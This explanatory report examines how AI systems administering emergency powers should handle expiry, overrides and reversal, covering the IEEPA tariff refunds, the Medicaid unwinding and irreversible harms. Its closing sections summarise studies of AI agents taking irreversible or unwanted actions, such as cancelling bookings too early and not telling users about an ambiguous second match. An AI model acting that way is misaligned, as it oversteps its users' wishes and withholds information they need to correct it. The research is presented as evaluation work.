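The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act provides a precedent for acting first and getting approval afterwards. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance without a court order but must apply to the special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance ends and the government generally cannot use what it collected as evidence. An override could similarly last 72 hours and then end unless a judge had confirmed that the record was wrong. It could also be single-use,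 like GateSeal, so that an agency could not issue one override after another, as the Energy Department has done with its 90-day orders.

Overriding the software would not make an action lawful. If a requisition power had expired at midnight, an official who restarted the system at 2 a.m. would be taking people's property without authority. Congress could prevent this by writing a short grace period for specified tasks into the statute, to be recorded separately. Otherwise, an override should cover only cases where the power is still legally in force and the record wrongly shows that it has lapsed.

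Every override also creates a security risk. The Lawfare agenda asks whether military AI should have legal limits that commanders cannot easily override, and how the government could be sure that an enemy would not exploit those limits. An enemy could attack the authority record to halt a lawful response. If that failed and commanders had an override, the enemy could try to steal it and make the system act unlawfully.

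Human staff could reduce the need for an override. If the record wrongly showed that the legal power had lapsed, officials could sign requisition orders on paper and telephone the drivers while engineers corrected the mistake. This would be slow, and the officials would be personally responsible for their reading of the law. The agency would also need to keep enough trained people to do the essential work without its AI system, and that expense becomes harder to justify the longer the system runs without a fault.

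## Can actions already taken be reversed?

Machine-enforced expiry can stop a system at its deadline, but it doesn't undo what the system did before then. Reversing those actions is a separate legal question, because the National Emergencies Act generally keeps them valid. That changes if a court finds that the president never had the power he used, as the Supreme Court did with the IEEPA tariffs. Customs officials have since refunded more than $115 billion, mostly through new software, making the tariffs a very large test of whether a government can reverse what it did under emergency authority.

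### What survives the end of an emergency

The sentence in the National Emergencies Act that ends the president's powers also contains a savings clause, 50 U.S.C. 1622(a). In the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a customs reference site, the powers "shall cease to be exercised" after the end date, but this does not affect actions already taken, unfinished proceedings, cases about earlier conduct, or rights and penalties that arose before that date. If a sanctions emergency ended on 1 June, a bank that broke the sanctions on 31 May would still owe its fine, and prosecutors could bring the case in July.

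The clause is less clear about half-finished actions. In the medical requisition example, the agency had sent orders to four owners who still held their goods when the power expired. If a clause like this one applied, the agency could argue that each order was an action already taken and that collecting the goods would only complete it. The owners could reply that collection is a new exercise of the power, which the same sentence forbids. Both readings are plausible, so the agent was right to suspend collection and ask the lawyers.

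The clause covers emergencies that end on a date set in a joint resolution or a presidential proclamation, but it does not mention those that expire because the president failed to renew them. Software that followed the text literally would not apply the clause to these emergencies. Courts would probably uphold actions taken before such an emergency expired anyway, because officials had the power when they acted. The question has hardly come up, since only one emergency has clearly ended that way.

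For sanctions, a second clause, 50 U.S.C. 1706, preserves some powers as well as past actions. The clause, quoted in LegalFix's *§ 1706. Savings provisions*, lets a president keep foreign property blocked after an emergency ends because of claims involving the foreign country. George W. Bush did so in 2003 when he ended the emergencies over Yugoslavia. Without such a rule, money that could have paid creditors might leave the country as soon as the emergency ended.

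FindLaw's *§ 1706. Savings provisions* shows that the president must then report to Congress every six months and that section 1706 overrides the National Emergencies Act where the two conflict. But the section sets no end date for the blocking. A payment filter would therefore need a separate entry in the authority record for this leftover power, one that lists the blocked property and has no expiry date.

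Neither clause requires officials to return anything. An agency that programmed its system to cancel penalties when an emergency ended would conflict with section 1622, which preserves them. Automatic reversal would therefore need a new law. Congress would have to choose which actions to undo, protect people who had relied on them, and appropriate the money, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only under an appropriation. The ARTICLE ONE Act would allow limited reversal by returning uncommitted funds and terminating contracts.

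### Expired authority and authority that never existed

Both savings clauses assume that the president had the power while the emergency lasted. But the tariff ruling of 20 February 2026 meant that IEEPA had never authorized the duties, as Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) explains, so the government had collected them without legal authority from the first day. The emergencies themselves had not ended, so the savings clause in section 1622 did not apply.

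In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the US Supreme Court treated an unconstitutional law as though no legislature had ever passed it. The Court retreated from this position in *Chicot County Drainage District v. Baxter State Bank* (1940), because people act on a law before anyone knows it is invalid, and a later ruling cannot always erase the consequences. Since *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), when the Court applies a ruling on federal law to the parties before it, that ruling also governs earlier events in every case that is still open, but closed cases usually stay closed. For importers, a great deal of money has depended on when a customs charge counts as closed.

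### Abrogation and annulment

*Changing Legal Systems*, a 2010 paper by Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, uses formal logic to model the difference between abrogation and annulment. Abrogation repeals a rule for the future and leaves its earlier effects in place. Annulment removes the rule as if it had never existed, which usually cancels its earlier effects too. Expiry works like abrogation, while the tariff ruling was closer to annulment.

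*Governing Governance* (2017) uses defeasible logic, which handles rules with exceptions, and describes its three types of rule. The conclusion of a strict rule always follows if the rule's conditions hold. The conclusion of a defeasible rule follows unless another rule rebuts it. A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.

A simplified example needs one rule of each of the last two types and a rule about refunds. Suppose that an importer who brings in shipment *g* on day *t* owes a duty:

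*enters(g, t)* ⇒ *owes(g)*

Shipment A arrives on day 10, and its importer pays the duty. The law changes on day 30, and shipment B arrives on day 40. Abrogation limits the duty rule to days before day 30, while annulment removes it for every day. Whether an importer owes the duty therefore depends on the shipment's date and on which version of the law the reader applies.

| Version of the law | Duty on A (day 10) | Duty on B (day 40) |
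|---|---|---|
| As it stood on day 20 | Owed | Would be owed |
| After abrogation | Owed | Not owed |
| After annulment | Not owed | Not owed |

The refund rule gives money back to anyone who paid a duty that was not owed:

*paid(g)* and *not owes(g)* ⇒ *refund(g)*

After abrogation, the importer of A gets nothing, because the duty was owed when the goods arrived. After annulment, the importer gets a refund. A defeater can then protect closed cases:

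*closed(g)* ⇝ *not refund(g)*

If the file on shipment A is closed, the defeater blocks the refund but does not imply that the duty was lawful. Justice Department lawyers took roughly this position on some of the tariff refunds.

The sample authority record for the requisition power had a start date and an expiry date, which can express abrogation but not annulment. It would also need a field for a ruling that the power was void from the start, with the date of the ruling. Officials should not overwrite the old entry, because the law in the example did require the duty on day 20, and a court may later want to know whether an agent followed the record as it stood that day. Databases that store both the period a fact applies to and the time someone recorded it are called bitemporal, and banks and insurers already use them.

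### Rollback and compensating actions

Computer scientists make a similar distinction between rollback and compensation. A database normally groups related changes into a transaction. If a step fails partway through, the database rolls the transaction back by restoring the earlier values, and other users never see the unfinished changes. This works because the database can keep other users away from the data for the fraction of a second the transaction takes. It would not work for an emergency program, which runs for months and produces results that people act on the same day.

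Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for long-running work in "Sagas" (1987). They split a long transaction into short steps, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and gave each step a compensating action, *C*, which offsets it. If the work has to stop after step *j*, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

A compensating action offsets an earlier action without restoring the old state, because other people may have changed that state in the meantime. Suppose a flight has 50 bookings, a saga adds one, and two more customers then book, making 53. If the saga has to be undone, restoring the saved figure of 50 would wipe out the two later bookings, so the compensating action should subtract one and leave 52. Governments can likewise offset a duty with a refund, or a requisition with payment when the owner's goods are already in use.

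Sagas work only if every step has a compensating action. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that delays steps without one. In its example, an AI agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The agent can cancel the bookings, perhaps for a fee, but cannot recall the email, so the software lets the bookings go ahead and holds the email until everything else has succeeded.

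An agency could apply the same idea to emergency powers. It could seize goods under a disputed order but wait to sell or destroy them until the owner's deadline to challenge the order had passed. That would make the seizure easier to reverse, though the agency could not always wait in a real emergency.

### How well AI agents undo actions

Research on undo for AI agents is recent and sparse. In a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and fewer still dealt with effects outside the agent, such as payments. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a developer can always cut back what an agent has read and concluded, but can only partly roll back its effects on the world. *SagaLLM* (2025) applied the saga method to groups of agents working on shared plans.

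*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The system must have recorded that state in full, the agent must have permission to write it back, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the change. Emergency actions rarely meet the third condition because they are meant to affect outsiders.

They also sorted 536 software tools that agents can use into five classes, and put 115 of the 203 tools that change something in the least reversible class. These labels are a draft. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI suggestions, and his ratings matched the draft for only 75. He rated most of the others less reversible, so the draft may overstate how reversible the tools are. In their experiments with files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later edits, for the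 same reason that restoring the old seat count would.

Other experiments measured how often agents recover when something goes wrong.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UndoBench | Finish correctly after a confirmation gets lost | 47 percent, against 84 percent with no fault |
| Lost in Recovery | Restore an earlier state on a desktop computer without being asked | Below 1 percent for the best open model |
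| Atomix | Complete retail service tasks with frequent faults and no stray effects | 57 percent, against 0 to 7 percent for most other methods |

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied a fault that would matter a great deal in a refund program, in which an agent's payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent assumes the payment failed and pays again. Agents that simply retried created duplicates in 53 percent of trials. The study's 47 percent recovery rate counts only tasks that the agents could complete without a fault. The main study used two small open models, and further tests on commercial models showed the same gap between completing tasks and recovering from faults.

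The best remedy was in the payment system rather than the agent. If each request carries a unique number and the server stores it, the server can ignore repeats. In both payment tasks where the server did this, agents recovered every time and never paid twice. In five tasks without this protection, plain retrying duplicated the action in all 400 trials. A refund system should therefore give every refund its own number before any agent handles it.

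*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) pushed agents off course during ordinary computer tasks and tested whether they could return to the earlier state. The agents rarely tried. Telling them to go back and describing that state raised success by 17.86 percentage points on average, so they had some ability to recover that they weren't using. Agents trained heavily to complete tasks gained least, and the researchers suspect that this training weakened their ability to go back. Adding a recovery step to whole tasks made little difference to the best model and may have hurt weaker ones, because a failed recovery can make things worse.

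Replaying work from a saved checkpoint did almost as well as Atomix, at 53 percent, and with 30 tasks per method the gap means little. Atomix had a clearer advantage with actions that nobody can undo. In a separate test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

All these experiments used models weaker than the best available in December 2026, so the success rates will soon be out of date. Better models may check an account before repeating a payment, but this will only help if the account is accurate.

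Reversing an action also requires someone to decide what a good repair is. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people to choose between plans for repairing damage done by an AI agent. People tended to prefer quick, narrow fixes to thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair of plans, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). In a government program, a statute or regulation should define what a good repair is, so that the people affected can contest the definition.

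### Refunding the tariffs

*Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 330,000 importers had paid the IEEPA tariffs. Customs put the total at up to $166 billion across more than 53 million entries, the filings importers make for their shipments.

Officials switched off the tariff codes for new imports on 24 February, but some earlier imports were still awaiting a final calculation of duty. Customs makes this calculation, called liquidation, typically about ten months after goods arrive. *Forthwith, Part II* (Crouch, 2026) found that in early March the automated system was still liquidating older entries with the unlawful duties included, because nobody had programmed it to remove them. An agency that stops using a power therefore also has to find every later step that depends on it.

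On 4 March Richard Eaton, a judge on the US Court of International Trade, ordered customs to leave the tariffs out when it calculated the final duties on open entries. He held that every importer of record (the person or company legally responsible for an entry) was entitled to benefit from the Supreme Court's ruling. His later *Amended Order* (2026) repeated that holding.

Customs then built a refund tool called CAPE inside its existing online system. An importer or customs broker uploads a list of entry numbers. The software checks the file, removes the IEEPA duty from each valid entry, recalculates what the importer owed and sends the refund with interest to the Treasury for payment. Because the IEEPA tariffs had their own codes, software could separate them from other duties on the same shipment. An emergency program whose actions weren't recorded separately would be far harder to reverse.

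| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| 20 April | CAPE opens, 59 days after the Supreme Court's ruling |
| 26 April | 47,315 of 75,306 lists have passed the file checks |
| About 11 May | First refunds |
| 31 July | About $100 billion refunded |
| 6 October | Start date for the phase covering older, closed entries |
| 8 October | Court certifies a class action for importers |

The April figures come from Steptoe's *CBP CAPE Mechanism Begins Processing IEEPA Tariff Refunds*. By the end of July, customs had accepted 25.1 million entries and reprocessed about 17.7 million of them, according to Thomson Reuters' *IEEPA duty refund processing update*. The reprocessed entries were a third of all entries but accounted for roughly 60 percent of the money owed. Rogelberg reports that refunds passed $115 billion in August. The newest total, from Treasury data cited in Clementine's *Tariff Refunds Have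 Outrun Tariff Revenue Since May* (2026), is $134 billion from May through September. This total probably includes some ordinary customs refunds.

Refunding $100 billion in just over five months was fast for a customs system not designed to reverse a worldwide tariff, but stopping the tariffs took only four days. Many delays came from small errors, such as an importer's name that did not match the entry or a file in the wrong format. In mid-July, 9,837 refunds were waiting because importers had not supplied bank details. Customs also had to correct a report that overstated the value of refunds it had processed, according to PPAI's *CBP Issues Over $20B in IEEPA Refunds in First Month*.

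CAPE also shows how a reversal could go wrong on a large scale. Law360's *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'* reports that customs delayed the next phase in August to make sure the software did not affect other duties by mistake. One shipment can carry several duties, so an error repeated across millions of entries could have refunded money the government was entitled to keep.

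### Closed entries and importers who have not sued

A liquidation normally becomes final after 180 days unless the importer protests. Customs estimated that final entries accounted for about $11.4 billion of the tariffs, according to Liberty Justice Center's *Project TERRA*. The government says it cannot reopen them without a court order, so in July Eaton began issuing orders in individual cases (*CIT Orders Refunds for Finally Liquidated IEEPA Entries*, 2026).

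The government also argues that the court can issue such orders only for importers who have sued. An appeal on this point was pending, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' notes. According to a headline on the page of Walczyk's *May 12 CAPE Update from CBP*, the customs tool began accepting closed entries in late October from importers who had sued before 14 August. The law firm Troutman warns that the two-year limit for suing will start to run out for some importers in February 2027.

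An importer who takes no action receives no refund, even though the Supreme Court has ruled that the duty was unlawful. Lawyers in the class action, *Freestyle World v. United States*, asked the court on 10 November to order refunds for all class members, whether or not they had sued. As with approval and disapproval rules, the outcome depends on who has to act. The government already has records of who paid, so it could start the refund process itself at little extra cost.

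Thousands of importers remained unpaid in November. Rogelberg lists small businesses that lacked legal help or the right paperwork, and online shoppers who paid the tariff through a larger company that acted as the importer. Recovering the money was hardest for these groups, which had the least at stake.

### Losses that refunds did not reach

Refunds go to the importer of record, who may not have borne the cost. Suppose a shop imports a $100 lamp, pays a $10 tariff and raises its price by $8. After the ruling, the shop gets back $10 plus interest, although the tariff reduced its profit on the lamp by only $2. The customer gets nothing unless the shop chooses to share the refund. CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs* reports that some of the refunded money is reaching consumers. Nobody could trace all of the tariff cost to the people who bore it, since prices also reflect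 wages, rents and other costs.

Interest compensates importers for waiting for their refunds, but not for sales they lost because their prices rose. A foreign supplier that cut its prices to keep an American customer cannot claim a refund, and refunds do not reopen shops that closed in 2025. A compensating action offsets only what the system recorded. CAPE could reverse the tariff payments because customs had logged them, but it had no data on lost orders or on how much of each tariff a business had passed on.

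### When reversal does harm

Unlike refunding an unlawful tax, withdrawing a benefit takes something away from people, and mistakes can hurt those who did nothing wrong. The end of pandemic-era Medicaid coverage shows the risk of withdrawing benefits by computer. Medicaid is the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes, run by the states with federal money.

In March 2020 Congress offered states extra Medicaid money if they kept nearly everyone enrolled during the Covid-19 public health emergency, even people whose incomes had risen. In late 2022 it set the requirement to end on 31 March 2023, regardless of when the emergency ended. From April, states could again remove people. This was not a full reversal, because states did not cancel coverage for earlier months. But they had to recheck the eligibility of about 94 million people, and they relied heavily on software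 to do it.

By September 2024, states had removed more than 25 million people from Medicaid, according to KFF, a health policy research organization. About 69 percent of them lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as not returning a form, not because the state had found them ineligible. Some of these people had other insurance and ignored the letters. Others never received the letters or did not understand what they had to do. In a KFF survey published in April 2024, 47 percent of adults who had lost coverage were back on Medicaid, which suggests that many had been eligible all along. Another 23 percent had no insurance.

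Automated renewals caused part of the problem. Federal rules require states to check their existing data, such as wage records, before asking people for paperwork. Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so each person needs a separate check, but many state systems checked the whole household together. If a mother's income was too high or the system could not confirm it, the state sent a form. If nobody returned the form, her children could lose coverage even though the state's own data showed they qualified.

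Federal officials told states in August 2023 to look for this error. By late September, 29 states and the District of Columbia had reported it, and nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, were due to get their coverage back. That is only about 2 percent of the people states eventually removed, but all from a single programming error. States could restore coverage for the missing months and pay old bills, but they could not undo the months a child had gone without an inhaler.

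Something like the renewal error could happen if a government system automatically withdrew every permit, benefit or exemption granted under an emergency power. The software would act on records that contained mistakes, and the error would affect thousands of people before anyone noticed.

### Staged wind-down, notice and appeal

The safest approach is to stop new actions at once but reverse old ones in stages. Congress did part of this for Medicaid. It gave states 12 months to start rechecking everyone's eligibility and 14 months to finish, and it reduced the extra federal money in steps through 2023, from 6.2 percentage points to 5, then 2.5, then 1.5. States still wrongly removed half a million people, so a longer timetable does not replace checks on individual decisions.

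American law already requires some of those checks. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, because the person may have nothing else to live on. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set a more general test that weighs what the person could lose, how likely an error is, and what extra procedure would cost. Poor records make errors in automated reversal more likely, which strengthens the case for a hearing first. The test gives little reason to hold a hearing before a tariff refund, because the importer can only gain.

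A statute on reversal could therefore treat actions differently depending on who would be harmed by a mistake. The table applies this distinction to the requisition example and other emergency actions, assuming that Congress has authorized reversal or a court has found the power void.

| Earlier action | What the system does when the power ends | How reversal happens |
|---|---|---|
| Collected a duty or fine | Stops collecting and lists every payment | Refunds the recorded payer automatically |
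| Froze a bank account | Keeps it frozen for a few days | Releases it unless officials show another legal basis |
| Stored requisitioned masks | Keeps them safe | Offers them back to the owner |
| Gave a ventilator to a patient | Leaves it in use | Pays the owner |
| Granted a permit or benefit | Leaves it in force | Sends notice, then allows time to reply and appeal before withdrawing it |

For permits and benefits, the notice should state what the agency plans to withdraw, which record it relied on and how to correct that record. Permits and benefits should continue during an appeal, as Medicaid coverage generally does if the person appeals in time. The agency should also run the software on a small sample and have staff check the results before sending any notices. Checking a few hundred households with children could have exposed the Medicaid error before anyone lost coverage.

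Reversing an unlawful action in stages lets the government hold on longer to money or property it had no right to take. An agency that wants to keep a program going also has a reason to review slowly. The statute would therefore need a deadline for each stage and a default outcome if the agency misses it. For a frozen account or an unpaid refund, the default should favor the owner. A benefit that someone depends on should stay in place until the agency has decided the case.

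## Emergency actions that cannot be undone

Refunds, hearings and staged wind-downs can undo much of what a government does under emergency authority, but they cannot reverse a death or return the years someone spent in a prison camp. Safeguards against such harm have to apply before the action, so lawmakers and designers need to know in advance which actions are irreversible.

*Revisable by Design* defines an AI agent's action as irreversible if no compensating action exists or if compensation would cost too much. Government actions need finer categories because a government can nearly always pay something. The table separates what officials can restore, what they can only pay for, and what nobody can bring back.

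| Harm and example | Can be restored | Can only be compensated | Lost for good | Does delay make it worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death and injury (boat strikes) | Health, after some injuries | Lasting disability, a family's lost income | The life | Yes, for the injured |
| Lost liberty (wartime internment) | Freedom, a clean legal record | Lost wages and property | The years | Yes, every day, and victims die unpaid |
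| Removal abroad (transfers to El Salvador) | Return and a hearing | Time in a foreign prison | The chance to object before removal | Yes, as courts lose their hold on the case |
| Disclosure (census records) | Secrecy of data not yet shared | Harm from misuse | Secrecy of what others have seen | Yes, as copies spread |
| Physical change (border wall) | Unspent money, some of the land | Damage to property | Some habitats and landscapes | Yes, while building continues |
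| Failed organizations and spent money (a frozen charity) | Frozen funds | Lost income | The organization and its work | Yes, often within weeks |
| Political power (a referendum under emergency rule) | A fair vote, if it comes soon | Almost nothing | Time in power and some decisions | Yes, because winners can change the rules |

### Death and lost years

The Trump administration justified its strikes on suspected drug boats by arguing that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The first strike, in September 2025, killed 11 people by the administration's count. In October two men survived a strike, and the United States sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador instead of prosecuting them. Ecuador released its citizen because prosecutors had no evidence that he had committed a crime in Ecuador. That does not prove he was innocent, but such a finding could still help him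 because he was alive, unlike the people killed in the strikes.

Governments sometimes pay the families of people they kill by mistake. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted the error within three weeks and later offered the family condolence payments.

The internment of Japanese Americans shows how little a government can return after taking people's liberty. It followed an executive order that Franklin Roosevelt signed in February 1942. The last camp closed in 1946, but no president formally withdrew the order until Gerald Ford did in February 1976. His proclamation stated that the order's authority had ended with the formal close of hostilities on 31 December 1946. This settled the order's legal status but returned nothing to the people who had been interned.

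The United States later repaired some of the harm it did by interning Japanese Americans during World War II. A 1948 law paid about $37 million for lost property, on claims of $148 million. In 1983 a federal court overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction for refusing to leave his home, a conviction the Supreme Court had upheld in 1944. The Civil Liberties Act of 1988 added an apology and $20,000 for each survivor, or about $18 a day for someone who had spent three years in a camp. The first checks went out in October 1990, and about 82,000 people received the money. The act paid nothing for people who had died before Ronald Reagan signed it, so the delay excluded many victims.

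### Removal beyond a court's reach

In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that lets a president detain and deport citizens of an enemy nation in wartime. He used it to send 137 Venezuelans he accused of belonging to a gang to a prison in El Salvador. The proclamation became public on 15 March and the planes left that evening. James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, told the government to turn them around, but the men arrived in El Salvador anyway. The administration denies that it violated his order. Boasberg found in December 2025 that it had denied the men due process and deported them in defiance of the court, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026).

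The men left the prison on 18 July 2025, after four months, when El Salvador sent Venezuela all 252 Venezuelans it had received from the United States, according to Amnesty International. That number includes men deported under ordinary immigration law. In exchange, Venezuela freed ten Americans (CBS News' *10 Americans freed in prisoner swap between U.S., El Salvador and Venezuela*). But many of the men had fled Venezuela, and the swap did not include hearings on whether they belonged to a gang.

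In February 2026 Boasberg ordered the government to help, at its own expense, any of the 137 who had reached a third country and wanted to return. Others could pursue their cases from abroad. Their lawyers could not tell the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia how many were still in Venezuela or wanted to continue their cases. Associated Press' *Judge says US must help bring back a handful of Venezuelans* (2026) describes those covered by the return order as a handful.

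The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 September, two of the three judges seemed to doubt that the men had a right to return, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao asked for evidence that the United States could have made El Salvador produce a prisoner on command, since American courts might otherwise have no jurisdiction. Judge A. Raymond Randolph suggested that the men already had their remedy because they were free. Their lawyer replied that the proper remedy was to bring them back, not to release them in the country they had fled.

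Deporting people can also end their lawsuit over the power. In August 2026 another appeals court dismissed a challenge to Trump's use of the Alien Enemies Act because the government had deported the three people who brought it (ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026)).

Kilmar Abrego Garcia's case shows that return is possible. The Maryland resident was among 23 Salvadorans deported at about the same time, according to Straight Arrow News' *Over 250 Venezuelans sent home, 10 Americans released in prisoner swap*. The government admitted that it had sent him to El Salvador by mistake, and in June 2025 it brought him back to face criminal charges. Boasberg cited his return as a precedent, according to *Federal judge orders deported Venezuelans to be returned to US* (Sorace, Spunt and Sonkin, 2026). One of the Venezuelans is suing the government for damages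 (Law360's *Venezuelan Sent To CECOT Says His Tort Suit Belongs In DC*).

### Records, land and money

The internment also led to a disclosure that could not be reversed. The Second War Powers Act of 1942 let the Census Bureau share individual answers that the law had required it to keep secret. In 2007 the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer reported that the bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area in 1943. The power to share answers ended in 1947, which protected future answers, but the Secret Service had already received the names and addresses.

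Waghmare and Sufi likewise put any message an AI agent intends for outsiders in their least reversible class, even if the agent can delete it later. Although an agency's backup would restore a damaged file, it would not make a leaked file secret again.

Part of the border wall funding was easier to reverse. Trump's 2019 emergency gave him access to $3.6 billion that Congress had approved for 127 military construction projects, including a middle school at Fort Campbell in Kentucky. The money paid for some of the roughly 458 miles of barrier that his first administration built, most of which replaced older fencing. After Biden ended the emergency in 2021, his administration returned more than $2 billion to 66 of the delayed projects.

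Crews could remove the finished sections of the wall at further expense, but they could not restore a hillside that builders had blasted to make room for them. Each additional month of construction had left more to repair. A 2023 legal settlement required openings in the wall for wildlife, which was cheaper than removing the sections.

Unfreezing an account restores access to the money but may not undo the harm the freeze caused. In February 2006 the Treasury froze the funds of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, under IEEPA while it investigated possible links to Hamas. A federal judge ruled in 2009 that the government had violated the Constitution by freezing the funds without a warrant. A settlement eventually released the money, but KindHearts had been unable to operate for more than five years. It paid its debts, gave what was left to other charities and dissolved. A business with a weekly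 payroll would probably have failed much sooner.

### Political power

Turkey declared a state of emergency after an attempted coup in July 2016. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, it held a referendum on replacing its parliamentary system with a powerful presidency. The government had already closed news outlets by decree and jailed opposition politicians, and international observers reported that the two sides did not campaign on equal terms. The change passed with 51 percent of the vote. The government let the emergency expire in July 2018, ten days after Recep Tayyip Erdoğan took office under the new system. The emergency ended as the law intended, but the president kept his new powers.

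American presidents have no general emergency power over elections, but some of Trump's allies have urged him to claim one. After he lost in 2020, one of his lawyers proposed using IEEPA to seize voting machines, and Goitein writes that Trump seriously considered it. The act lets a president seize property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only if the property belongs to an enemy.

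A court can sometimes order a new vote before the winners take office. Austria's constitutional court annulled a presidential runoff in 2016, though not during an emergency, and the country voted again before anyone took office. Once in office, the winners can appoint judges and rewrite election laws, so a ruling a year later may come from a court they have reshaped.

### Why irreversible steps need a higher bar

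The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the value of keeping a choice open, called option value, in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974). They considered whether to build on wild land whose future value was uncertain. Someone who leaves the land alone can still build later, after learning more, but someone who builds cannot get the wilderness back. Comparing average benefits misses this difference and so leads to too much building.

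Suppose an agency thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company's medicine is contaminated, and it will have a conclusive test result in a week. The agency can destroy the medicine or lock it in a warehouse. Either step is worth 100 points if the medicine is contaminated. If the medicine is safe, destroying it loses 60 points because patients go without it, but locking it up loses only 10 because the agency can release it after the test.

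| Choice today | If contaminated | If sound | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy it | +100 | −60 | 20 |
| Lock it up and never release it | +100 | −60 | 20 |
| Lock it up and release it if the test is clear | +100 | −10 | 45 |

Destruction and permanent storage have the same expected benefit. Storage has an additional option value of 25 points because it allows a response to the test. Destruction would be the better choice only if it had some other advantage worth more than 25 points.

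Now suppose there is no secure warehouse, so the agency must either destroy the medicine today or leave it on sale until the result arrives. Let *p* be the chance of contamination, *L* the loss from destroying sound medicine, and *d* the extra harm from a week's delay if the medicine is contaminated. Waiting is better if

*p* × *d* < (1 − *p*) × *L*

With *p* at 50 percent and *L* at 60, the agency should wait unless the delay would do more than 60 points of harm. If *p* is 90 percent, that threshold falls to about 7 points. The case for waiting therefore depends on how sure officials already are and how much harm delay would do. They would also gain nothing by waiting if no test were coming that could tell them more.

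### Whether AI systems recognize irreversible steps

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 actions that AI agents took with software tools through the company's public interface. Only 0.8 percent of these actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way.

Those figures are weak evidence about emergency government work. Nearly half of the sampled actions came from software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version. Claude assigned the labels, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulations. An agent that froze accounts or arranged deportations would probably take irreversible steps much more often. The data also do not show whether the agents knew which steps were irreversible.

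*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise when they should not act. It used 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that an agent should act in one task and refuse or ask a question in the other. The best of 17 models got both right in 59.5 percent of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing a problem with the new booking, then told the user they could not go on. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at holding back.

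Newer models are much more careful when they can see a reason to be. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to take irreversible steps such as cancelling a named person's reservation. In one version, the search results showed one reservation but listed the number of matches as two. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 went ahead in more than half of their runs. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, always looked at the second record and never cancelled. When the search returned one record with no sign of another, the same three models went ahead in 93 to 100 percent of runs.

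A sanctions filter could freeze the wrong person's account in this way, because many people share a name. Better instructions to the model would not help if its search tool did not show the second match. Zhao and colleagues instead changed the tool. In a simulated shop where two customers had the same name and zip code, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations if the search returned the wrong customer first. With a tool that also checked the customer's street, agents completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and zip code. A government system could require a matching date of birth or passport number before freezing anything.

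Being able to undo an action can make agents less cautious. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a way to restore what they had changed, the agents that had been holding back acted more often. Most of the agents that went ahead despite signs of a second match usually did not tell the user about it, so the user had no reason to ask for a reversal.

Agents can also miss an irreversible step that looks harmless. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) describes a game in which an agent could go back in time once to change a fact, but could not change anything it had already read. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, opened the record they should have avoided in a quarter to three quarters of games. A reminder on every record prevented most of these mistakes in all but the oldest model. The game is artificial, but reading can also be irreversible in a real investigation, such as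 when an investigator opens a sealed medical file.

An agency that has tested one model cannot assume that the next will be at least as careful. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 had, though still rarely. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

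### Approval, delay or a ban

These results are a reason to keep a list of irreversible actions outside the model. The gate that checks an agent's requests against the authority record could hold this list and apply a stricter rule to each action on it. The following rules are inferred from the cases and experiments, and no government is known to use them.

| Type of action | Rule for the AI system |
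|---|---|
| Reversible, such as holding goods in storage | May act until its permission expires |
| Reversible at first, but more harmful with time, such as a freeze | May act for a few days, then needs a person's approval to continue |
| Irreversible, but able to wait, such as deportation | Must wait for notice, a chance to object and a person's approval |
| Irreversible and urgent, such as flooding land to save a town | May advise, but a person decides under conditions set in advance |
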